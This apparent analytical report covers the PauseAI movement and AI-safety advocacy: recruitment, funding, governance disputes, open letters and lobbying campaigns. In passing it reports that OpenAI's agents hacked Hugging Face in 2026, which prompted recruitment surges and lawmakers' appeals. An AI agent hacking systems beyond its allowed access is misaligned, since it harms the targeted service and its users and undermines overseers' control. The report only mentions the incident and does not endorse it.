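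PauseAI US organised a separate PauseCon in Washington for 11 to 14 April 2026, focused more narrowly on lobbying. Participants were to attend workshops, meet the staff of their own representatives and senators, and finish with a demonstration outside the Capitol.

### Does the research on recruitment transfer?

Da Rui and Fournes base their approach on studies of how people join movements. The best known is the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 analysis of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in which volunteers, many of them white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register Black voters. McAdam compared applicants who went with those who withdrew. The two groups differed little in conviction, since nearly all applicants believed in the cause, but those who went had more social ties to other participants and more experience of activism.

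This result may not fully apply to PauseAI. Freedom Summer volunteers risked beatings and murder, whereas PauseAI mostly asks people to hand out flyers, write letters and join legal marches. A friend's presence presumably matters less when the risk is low. McAdam also studied only people who had applied, so his findings are better evidence of how to turn applicants into participants than of how to find applicants.

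News seems to bring PauseAI many of its applicants, because sign-ups have jumped too suddenly for friends' invitations to explain. In mid-2026, around 200 people a month applied to volunteer. Sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Formosa Deportiva, and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone.

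Personal ties may still determine who stays. One volunteer became worried about AI in 2025 by listening to podcasts. In January 2026 he found a recorded talk from the London PauseCon, which persuaded him to join the Discord server. In Brussels he had his first in-person meeting with people who shared his concern. He then quit his job and has volunteered full time since March 2026. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that podcasts and recorded talks can attract people and personal contact can deepen their commitment.

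Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) is a closer match because it covers American civic associations whose local chapters, like PauseAI's, relied on ordinary volunteers to influence policy. The most active chapters mobilised large numbers of people for single actions, but also organised, giving volunteers responsibility and developing them as leaders. This supports PauseAI's emphasis on training, although a comparison between chapters can't rule out that the active ones attracted better volunteers.

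In the third source, *How Behavior Spreads* (2018), Damon Centola argues that news can spread through a single casual contact, but people usually take up demanding or controversial behaviour only after several people they know have done so. He calls this complex contagion. In one of his experiments, people joined an online health forum more readily when they belonged to tightly knit networks, where several contacts could encourage them. Joining a health forum is much less controversial than publicly calling for a halt to AI, so the experiment is only suggestive here.

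If Centola is right, PauseAI may spread its members too thinly to recruit well by trying to appear in as many countries as possible. Ten volunteers in one city can reinforce one another's influence on the same friends and colleagues, which they couldn't do from ten different cities. PauseAI could test this with the contact database it was setting up in 2026, by recording whether each newcomer already knew a member, how soon they came to a meeting and whether they were still active six months later.

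### What it costs

PauseAI's spending of under $600,000 since 2023 comes to roughly $200,000 a year. Da Rui and Fournes set out what three larger annual budgets would buy:

- **$300,000** would keep the executive team employed and pay for two PauseCons a year.
- **About $1 million** would add directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organisers and start-up money for chapters. New chapters in Asia would be a priority.
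- **About $3.5 million** would pay for five regional organisers, senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team and the group's first paid campaigns. Support for chapters would grow roughly tenfold.

The lowest figure is higher than PauseAI's average spending because the organisation now has paid executives. Fournes is more than 80% confident that, with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build "a large, aligned and effective movement in under two years". He made this forecast while asking for the money, and there isn't much to check it against because nobody has built a movement on this subject before. A more modest argument for funding is that volunteers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, even before the surge in September.

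Under the new federal structure, chapters are supposed to become separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. Global had paid for all of it but promised support only until the end of June 2026. The chapter appealed for core funding on Manifund, a site where donors offer to fund projects. It reported that it had about three months of money left at minimal spending, and that it had raised about £13,000 from individuals in the previous two months. At that pace it would raise £78,000 a year, about three-quarters of what it needs. The appeal had no offers when the chapter reported these figures.

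PauseAI Global expected to run out of money in October 2026. In the comments on their post, its leaders announced a donation that would fund two more months, and said that volunteers would run the organisation again if it couldn't raise the rest. A reader asked how they were telling volunteers about the shortfall, since volunteers might want to know whether the team they relied on would still exist in six months. PauseAI replied that the post was part of being open about it, but that it didn't want to worry people more than necessary.

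The federation continued past its deadline. In September it held protests in Paris, London and Berlin, and in October Fournes was still its chief executive. The British chapter was also still active. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira (2026) invited people to its November march. It is unclear how much money either organisation raised or how long it will last. In late November Gates still thought grassroots groups were far worse funded than other parts of AI safety, and warned that a constant shortage of money makes groups too cautious to act.

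The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, about 85 times PauseAI's yearly average, and Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at around ten times PauseAI's. These organisations do different work, so the figures can't show which uses its money more effectively. But because PauseAI has had much less money, its record is weak evidence of what a well-funded grassroots campaign could achieve.

Funding can also damage a campaign's grassroots reputation. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, offered organisers $2,000 a week to each coordinate about a dozen college campuses. The group hadn't disclosed its donors, and a critic accused it of astroturfing, which means presenting a funded campaign as a spontaneous one. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, has an anonymous backer who works in the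 AI industry.

PauseAI pays its volunteers far less than Irreplaceable, which offers roughly €2,100 for one week. For 2026, PauseAI asked donors for €21,000 to fund ten stipends of €2,100 each. Low pay protects PauseAI from the charge of astroturfing, but it also limits full-time organising to people with savings or another income, who may not resemble the voters the campaign claims to represent.

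### Who decides, and how a movement drifts

Until December 2025, PauseAI was run by a leadership team of around twenty people, and different members attended each meeting. They made many decisions on a sprawling Discord server. This kind of arrangement makes it hard to know what the group has decided or who has to carry it out. The new executive team reports to a board and records its decisions in a shared database, following the rule that "if it is not written down, it does not exist". Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give their views through an advisory council.

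The change should make decisions faster, but it gives less power to the people who do much of the unpaid work. There isn't much evidence yet on whether it has helped. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters delivered the most visible successes of early 2026 and had largely planned them before the new structure was in place.

They also worry that as the movement grows, its focus will drift from catastrophic risk to a general dislike of AI. They watch for journalists who call the group Luddite, supporters who describe themselves as anti-technology and chapters that depart from the shared message. Global can respond by providing approved materials and, as a last resort, by revoking a chapter's licence. These tools control what a chapter publishes but have less effect on what its members want. Many new Australian members care more about other grievances than about extinction, and they may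 eventually expect their chapter to campaign on those.

Someone more powerful could also take over the movement's support. One reader passed on the argument that companies or politicians could use public pressure for a pause to win rules that entrench the leading AI companies, or to leave China alone in the lead. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator that critics say served the railways. On this view, quiet negotiation is safer than a mass movement because it gives outsiders less to capture.

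Another reader objected that the example counts against creating any regulator, whether or not a movement asked for it. This is a good reply to people who oppose all campaigning, but it doesn't settle whether public campaigns are easier to capture than private ones. PauseAI's leaders accept that the danger of capture is real and hope that members will learn to spot it. An Australian director described how this can work. After a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, the director raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, someone who had campaigned on climate change warned that companies could set up a sham version of such a scheme, and gave examples from greenwashing.

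### PauseAI US and the dispute over its tactics

PauseAI US has never been a chapter under the new charter. Elmore (2024) announced in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore* that it became a tax-exempt charity in its own right in December 2024. Until then, another organisation received donations on its behalf. An independent American charity can receive money that a foreign one can't easily get. For example, one reader of da Rui and Fournes' post was considering PauseAI US because most of the money they planned to give was in an American fund for charitable donations.

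This status hasn't made fundraising easy. In 2024 PauseAI US received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups. Elmore explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many charitable funders exclude political organisations like hers. PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026. It says it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, but its recruitment notice describes it as active in 20 cities. Some groups may have closed, or the notice may be older.

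The legal separation doesn't explain why relations became so bad. Much of the public argument is about how Elmore treats people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. She criticises them by name on X and argues that helping to advance AI is morally wrong.

One of the people she has criticised set out his complaints below da Rui and Fournes' post. He said she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, likened him to a supporter of slavery and speculated about his motives. He also objected to her attacks on Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, and on staff of a group that lobbies Congress for AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wants AI development to stop, had publicly opposed the attacks on Askell. The commenter argued that her behaviour makes it hard for others to work with PauseAI US, and said both PauseAI organisations had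 refused his requests to speak out against it. He had still told some people that giving to PauseAI US made sense if it matched their values.

The development director of PauseAI US defended Elmore, arguing that people who announce a job at an AI company otherwise hear almost only praise, and that a sceptical voice is useful. He thought even sales and design staff should face moral criticism, because they could find work elsewhere. He added that the organisation's priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff. But Elmore has written that her posts "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince", so her critics have reason to treat them as more than private opinions. A potential donor who read many of her posts thought her presence was probably good overall, and found it useful to consider whether cooperating with AI companies made people complicit.

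The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Elmore's colleague defends criticising people for where they work, while her critic mainly objects to personal insults. She could criticise people for where they work without insulting them. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that her posts had stopped anyone from joining an AI company. The loss of allies is easier to see, though the main testimony about it comes from someone she had attacked.

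The critic also thought PauseAI Global should have told donors more about how closely the two organisations had developed together. Its appeal covered the relationship in a single sentence. Global's staff replied that the history was too long to add to an already long post, that they wanted to describe it accurately and that Fournes would answer. Another reader thought disclaimers wouldn't help much, because anything either organisation does will affect the other's reputation while they share a name.

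### The countries that build frontier AI

Because of this separation, the federation has no chapter in the United States. It has none in China either. The reader who doubted that Australian lobbying could achieve as much as American lobbying was deciding where to donate, and a donor can send the same money to a group that works in Washington. The objection has less force for volunteers. An Australian director, a maths teacher, pointed out that he can't lobby American politicians as a constituent, so his realistic alternative to lobbying in Australia is to do much less.

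Donors have more reason to fund a chapter in Britain than in most countries other than the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the British chapter says OpenAI and Anthropic have their second-largest offices in the country. The government also showed at the Bletchley Park summit that it could bring other countries together on AI safety. But companies could move some of their work if Britain restricted it, and hosting a summit is much easier than getting the United States and China to accept a binding treaty.

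The careers organisation 80,000 Hours agrees that what other countries do still matters, but its *Feel powerless about AI risk?* treats the American government as the main route to a halt. It argues that if the government made AI risk its top priority, it could stop the race at home and then persuade or pressure China to follow. Someone who accepts this should probably give first to groups that lobby American politicians, and fund chapters elsewhere to build support for a treaty.

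A chapter would be harder to build in China. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes an independent AI safety field with almost no money. The country's 2016 charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government welcomes private money for schools and health care, but doesn't want independent political organising. A chapter that marches and lobbies could hardly operate there as it does in France or Germany.

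PauseAI's plans for Asia will therefore probably have to begin outside mainland China. Da Rui and Fournes hope that visible groups in several countries would weaken the belief that rival countries will never stop developing AI. A chapter in a neighbouring country might help persuade its government to support a treaty, but Americans would learn little from it about what China would accept. They would have to learn that from Chinese scientists and officials, and PauseAI has no chapter that can reach them.

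## Open letters, statements and petitions

An organisation can collect signatures without any chapters, as FLI does. An open letter depends mainly on who signs it and a petition on how many people do, though several AI campaigns have tried for both. PauseAI's chapters also run petitions. Da Rui and Fournes report that twelve of them collected thousands of signatures in a joint campaign around an AI summit in India.

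### How organisers build a signature campaign

Organisers increasingly keep the text short, because each extra claim gives someone a reason not to sign. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) runs to several hundred words, with footnotes. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023, and FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence has 30 words. But a short text can't explain how anyone would carry out the demand. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this objection to the superintelligence statement, according to the CAIS newsletter. The blogger Scott Alexander defended statements that only establish a consensus.

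Organisers then look for first signatories whose names will impress journalists and reassure the people they ask next. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the 2023 letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI invited them to sign. FLI dates the letter a week before the press reported it, and dates the superintelligence statement a month before its launch. Staff presumably used the time to collect names.

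Organisers also have to check that the signatures are real. The Future of Life Institute confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review every signature it publishes. It calls a signature "verified" only if staff have been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration that they signed.

Anonymous signatures are harder for outsiders to verify. A copy of the launch-day list for "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI companies, shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names (*Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir, 2026).

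Organisers try to launch open letters and statements when people are already paying attention. FLI's 2023 letter came out within weeks of GPT-4. In September 2025, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced a call for AI "red lines" in a speech at the UN General Assembly.

### Six campaigns compared

| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments impose a moratorium | Over 1,100 at launch and 31,810 by August 2026, including researchers and executives | No company paused |
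| CAIS statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds, including senior people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Hard to judge, since it named no specific action |
| Global call for AI red lines, September 2025 | Governments agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | Over 200 prominent people at launch, including ten Nobel laureates | Within days, a White House official rejected global governance of AI |
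| FLI's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 50,000 soon after launch, with famous names from left and right | Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for a ban in September 2026 |
| German professors' statement, organised by PauseAI Germany, by mid-2026 | The German government supports red lines | 152 professors | A *Die Zeit* newsletter and national radio mentioned it |
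| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch, later 1,324 | State lawmakers and company heads called for pacing in September |

The most powerful people in the industry have signed the texts that required the least of them. TIME pointed out that none of them had signed FLI's pause letter, but two months later many senior figures signed CAIS's one-sentence statement, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

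Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signatories warn that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask Washington to help develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown (text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They don't ask anybody to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted.

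OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, so its employees probably risked little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry as wanting to be able to slow down, though no company was willing to do so alone. A campaigner could use such a statement to show that a slowdown is a respectable idea, but couldn't honestly count its signatories as supporters of a pause.

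### The 2023 pause letter

FLI wanted the six-month pause to start immediately, to be public and verifiable, and to include all the important developers. The developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that they followed them. If the companies didn't agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling existing systems and continue other AI research. FLI also called for new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks on AI-generated content and public money for safety research.

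Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. Two days later, FLI suggested as an answer that the pause could cover all training runs above a set amount of computation, which researchers use as a rough measure of a system's power. Somebody would still have had to inspect the companies' data centres, and no agency had that job.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told people who worried about foreign competitors that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. But it also admitted that the safety measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to put them in place would therefore have revived the worry about competitors. FLI answered that even a short pause could help build the political will for the rest.

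Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to launch it, and people maliciously added false names to the list of signatories. FLI then tightened its checks, but it promised only that the names at the top of the long list were genuine.

Some of the genuine signatories had doubts as well. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the letter imperfect but right in spirit. Bengio, by contrast, explicitly endorsed the six-month length. FLI replied that signatories didn't have to agree with everything. This is reasonable for a general warning, but less so for a letter with one central demand, because readers assume that everyone who signed supports it.

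People who hadn't signed the letter criticised it for opposing reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite halt, thought FLI had asked for far too little.

No company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had predicted that the leading developers would ignore it. A year later, FLI observed that companies had invested vast sums in training bigger systems. Altman had said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. So even if OpenAI had trained nothing larger for six months, outsiders couldn't have known whether it was responding to the letter or following its existing plans.

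Within days of the launch, FLI claimed some early influence. It reported that UNESCO had used the letter to urge governments to adopt UNESCO's ethics principles faster, and that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission that week to stop new GPT releases. The UNESCO example is better evidence of influence, though UNESCO was promoting principles it already had. The center's founder, Marc Rotenberg, signed the letter, and lawyers can rarely prepare a complaint in a few days, so the center had probably started work on its complaint before the launch.

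### The criticism from AI ethics researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers FLI had cited in support. The letter claims that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, and the first work its footnotes cite for this is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of large language models, such as bias and energy use. These researchers don't think language models have any such intelligence.

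Critics of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2023 open letter objected that FLI was drawing attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", called ignoring those harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Timnit Gebru and others accused FLI of promoting a science-fiction scenario. Critics also thought the letter flattered AI companies, because a chatbot looks far more valuable as an early version of a mind that could replace humanity than as a program that imitates text and makes mistakes.

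FLI replied that the letter's argument didn't depend on AGI being near, because people could already misuse existing systems. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons. FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and job losses among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Marcus said he had signed because of risks such as AI-generated propaganda. That October, FLI and Encode published a joint letter proposing three US policies to address both present and future harms.

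In a 2023 interview, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance and answered that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes this as an example of how safety campaigners treat racism as a lesser problem. Tegmark's answer doesn't contradict FLI's claim to care about both kinds of harm, but it does show that he would put preventing extinction first if money or attention ran short.

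Silva also tried to measure the effect of such priorities on research, using a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the model was told to classify research on discrimination and other harms to people as ethics. A safety researcher who wrote mainly about racial bias would therefore have dropped out of the safety count. The rapid growth of safety research is harder to attribute to these definitions, but many things could have caused it, including the release of ChatGPT and new funding.

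The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against the ethics researchers' complaint as it applies to the general public. The complaint is more plausible for conference programmes, grants and politicians' time, which the experiments didn't measure.

No comparable experiment has tested whether warnings of extinction make AI companies look good. Their executives' willingness to sign the CAIS statement suggests they didn't expect it to hurt their business, though they may also simply have believed it.

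### Why FLI collects more names than PauseAI

A CeSIA member asked da Rui and Fournes about the gap between FLI's superintelligence statement and PauseAI's similar one, and thought PauseAI had a low reputation. CeSIA's survey had found support for slowing AI down, yet people seemed unwilling to associate with PauseAI. The member suggested that advocacy organisations may have lower status than research organisations. CeSIA had some experience with public statements, as one of the three organisers of the red-lines call.

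Fournes attributed the gap to FLI's larger budget and reach, and said PauseAI knew fewer famous people because it had less money. But he partly accepted the argument about status, saying that researchers like Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground.

Budgets explain less than Fournes implies, because FLI's budget pays for all of its work and a web page with a form costs little. FLI's contacts probably matter more. It had been organising open letters since 2015, when Stephen Hawking and Musk signed one on AI safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed another, against autonomous weapons, in 2018. By 2025 FLI knew many people who had signed before. Each famous signatory also raised FLI's standing with the next person it asked, so the effects of its reach and its reputation are hard to separate.

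PauseAI's name doesn't deter everyone from signing its texts. Professors signed its German chapter's statement, and politicians signed its British chapter's letter to Hassabis. However, neither text asked for a pause, so both are weak evidence of how many prominent people would support PauseAI's main demand. PauseAI could test the effect of its name by writing a text with a research centre and inviting academics to sign it, choosing at random which of the two organisations each invitation comes from. If the two groups replied differently, money couldn't explain the difference.

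Fournes also plays down the value of signatures, which he calls the "visible/top layer" of support. He says PauseAI is building a deeper layer of people who take responsibility for the issue and persuade those around them. This view is convenient for a group with few signatures, but it is also fair, since a signature doesn't show whether someone will do either of these things.

### What a signature count can show

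A good list of signatories shows that concern is common among people whose judgement others respect. The Future of Life Institute says it wanted the superintelligence statement to create "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush towards superintelligence, meaning that people know about the opposition and know that everybody else does too. People who are privately worried may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list removes that reason.

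Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market, but one who loses it on an unusual bet is blamed personally. Likewise, a politician who sees Nobel laureates and both left-wing and right-wing figures on a list of signatories can raise the subject without seeming eccentric. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with such a mixture, naming Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton.

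People can also learn from who doesn't sign a letter. In the same summer as "Pacing the Frontier", AI companies and others signed an open letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed. The company published its own position three days later, stressing the danger of misuse.

The number of signatures is less informative. The superintelligence statement's website showed 71,390 in late July 2026, while FLI's main site showed 134,015 about a week later. Either the total nearly doubled in a week or the two sites count differently. By September over a million people had signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, but that doesn't mean it has many times more committed supporters than the superintelligence statement, because signing takes a minute and nobody has to vote, donate or turn up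 to anything. Even among the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, only 70 added a public comment.

It is harder still to show that a letter changed policy. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to work together to "pace the frontier", in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They evidently took the phrase from the employees, who had used it in July. But they justified their appeal by citing the alarming behaviour of recent AI models, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that same July. The lawmakers might well have written even if no employee had signed anything.

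## Lobbying elected representatives

A politician can't tell from a long list of signatures how many signers live in their district. Constituents can show that they live there by writing to the politician or visiting the office themselves, which campaigners call grassroots lobbying. Da Rui and Fournes think it can help where briefings aren't enough. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who finds a briefing on AI risk convincing but does nothing because the voters who write to her write about other things.

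### From a first email to a meeting

The Australian volunteer who spent six hours on a first email works in IT automation and was new to advocacy. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's staff, a staffer said that frontier AI wasn't the MP's department, that the office couldn't do anything about it, and that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found the last claim implausible, because polls showed that most people were worried about AI, and left confused and demoralised. The volunteer later concluded that the office hadn't heard from constituents because few worried people ever write to anyone.

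PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* prepares beginners for meetings like this one. Its advice, with a last step that PauseAI has added since, comes to six steps:

1. **Find the representative.** Every American has three, a member of the House and two senators. The volunteer looks up their committees, their priorities and anything they have said about AI.
2. **Write.** The volunteer asks for a meeting through the politician's website and phones if two weeks pass without an answer. The meeting usually takes place four to six weeks after the first request.
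3. **Meet.** A meeting lasts about half an hour, usually with staff. The guide suggests five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem and a personal story, five for a specific request and ten for questions about the politician's views.
4. **Bring other constituents.** People from different backgrounds have different reasons for worrying, and together they show that the concern isn't one person's hobby.
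5. **Follow up.** The volunteer sends thanks straight away and a reminder after two weeks, then asks for another meeting after a month or more if there is something new to discuss.
6. **Log the reply.** PauseAI's new contact database is meant to record each contact and each response. A useful entry would also note what the volunteer asked for and whether the politician later did it.

The Australian volunteer would have learned from the second half of the first step whether the MP had any role in AI policy. For an office that says it has no such role, the guide suggests that a volunteer without a bill to support ask the politician to raise AI safety with colleagues, which any MP can do.

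The Australian chapter now tells newcomers that contacting their MP matters more than how they word the message. Its volunteers compare the replies they get but are still working out how to track which actions have an effect. They will also meet an MP on behalf of someone who would rather not go. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter and asked one of the chapter's directors to attend instead. This is better than turning the meeting down, but a visitor from another state can't vote for the MP, so the meeting does less to show that the MP's own voters care about the issue.

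American volunteers also have to choose where to meet. The guide ranks even an online meeting with a politician's Washington office above a visit to the local one, because Washington staff handle policy while local staff mostly help constituents with their own problems. In mid-2026, however, PauseAI US prioritised meetings in volunteers' home districts. A local office is a worse place to discuss the details of a treaty, but a group can bring ten constituents there cheaply.

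Local lobbying can be done alongside a job. The founder of a local lobbying coalition in Pittsburgh estimated in *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* that the work takes two to six hours a week.

### Many short messages

PauseAI's Activoice tool reduces those six hours to less than a minute. Each chapter enters its own list of politicians, and a supporter uses the tool to send one of them a personalised email. Activoice also gave PauseAI its first real figures on how many supporters take part in a campaign.

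PauseAI tried mass emailing across borders before the AI Impact Summit, which brought political leaders and company heads to New Delhi in February 2026. On its page *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, PauseAI asked visitors to sign a petition and to email the people who influence their country's position on AI. Visitors answered a couple of questions, checked a drafted message and sent it from their own email addresses. The campaign called for mandatory independent safety tests, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments between countries, but not for a pause.

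Da Rui and Fournes report that the twelve chapters involved generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, and consider the campaign a successful test of the federation's infrastructure. "Thousands" is much vaguer than the figures PauseAI had promised to publish, which were how many people took part and how many policymakers they contacted. The petition had 1,000 signatures four days before the summit, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026). The page of an Australian petition supported by PauseAI Australia shows 6,796 signatures, apparently the final count.

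Even when supporters send thousands of emails, each politician may receive very few. If supporters sent 3,000, split evenly among fourteen countries with twenty politicians on each list, each politician would receive about eleven. A campaign confined to one country or one parliamentary committee could put far more pressure on each politician with the same number of supporters.

Other groups offer similar tools. At a monthly workshop described in *Grassroots action workshop*, PauseAI US teaches people to use Muster, a service that looks up their senators and representative, fills in an email they can edit, and connects their phone calls. PauseAI US counts over 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. Through *Mail your MP*, it will also print a constituent's letter and post it to a British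 MP.

Sceptics say that a flood of clumsy letters won't persuade anyone, but Da Rui and Fournes reply that politicians don't judge these letters by their prose. The pair leave the argument to policy experts and think the letters matter because each writer has taken the time to work out whom to contact and what to say, and will probably remember the issue at the next election. This is a good defence of the Australian volunteer's six hours but a weaker one of Activoice, which works out whom to contact and what to say for the sender.

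### Do messages change votes?

Legislative staff distinguish between personal and standard messages. The Congressional Management Foundation, a Washington non-profit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed staff about what influences an undecided politician. About nine in ten said individually written emails had at least some influence, compared with a little over half for form emails. *Talking to Congress*, a review of research on constituent contact, reports that fewer than 50 personalised messages can be enough to make an office consider a request.

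Staff have a reason to say that they listen to voters, so these answers may exaggerate voters' influence. The answers also predate tools that can word each email slightly differently. Once offices learn to expect such emails, personal wording will probably count for less, and phone calls and visits will count for more.

Experiments avoid relying on what staff say. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Bergan studied a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Campaigners directed supporters' emails to a randomly chosen group of state legislators, so a difference between that group's votes and the other legislators' votes could be attributed to the emails. Legislators in the emailed group were about 20 percentage points more likely to support the bill. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole reported an effect of about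 12 points from a similar experiment in Michigan, which used phone calls about an anti-bullying bill.

These effects are large for such an inexpensive method, but neither setting is much like the politics of frontier AI. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, who each represent a few thousand people, earn $100 a year and have no personal staff, so a handful of emails stands out more there than it would in a US senator's office. Smoking and bullying were also familiar subjects, and nobody argued that restricting them would benefit a rival power, as some do about AI.

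In both experiments, supporters also contacted legislators about a bill that was about to be voted on. The India campaign had no such bill, so the experiments give little reason to expect much from it. They are better evidence for saving the tools for a scheduled vote, and PauseAI's guide recommends meeting an office at least one or two weeks before a vote.

### Longer conversations with fewer politicians

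PauseAI's German chapter works mainly through meetings. It has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about 6% of the total, and cooperates closely with ControlAI, with which it has held an event in the parliament. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers, although if its volunteers' experience matches the guide, many of these were with staff. Neither PauseAI group has published how many politicians took a new position afterwards.

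ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts, and about three of its staff work on this outreach. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* lists five stages: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in parliament. Staff revise the briefing every week based on how the last meetings went. To get a hearing in other countries, ControlAI tells Canadian, German and American politicians that dozens of British ones have already signed.

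By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the campaign statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, as well as more than 90 congressional offices.

About 48.5% of the British politicians who met campaigners and didn't already support the campaign signed afterwards. These politicians had agreed to meet an organisation they probably hadn't heard of, so they were presumably more interested than those who ignored its emails. The rate leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings were first briefings, the rate would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatories, so many of the others probably signed by email or before their briefing began.

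The statement mentions the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The signatories haven't endorsed a pause, although ControlAI itself wants nobody to build superintelligence. Lgonza considers it a fairly demanding statement to sign. The warning about superintelligence is unusual for a politician, but a member of the governing party takes little risk by asking ministers to do what they promised.

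In a post, Lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find that its briefings are among the most efficient ways to recruit politicians. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The table uses their figures for the campaigns that are easiest to compare. The last column divides each campaign's yearly total by the number of staff who worked on parliament.

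| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time taken | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
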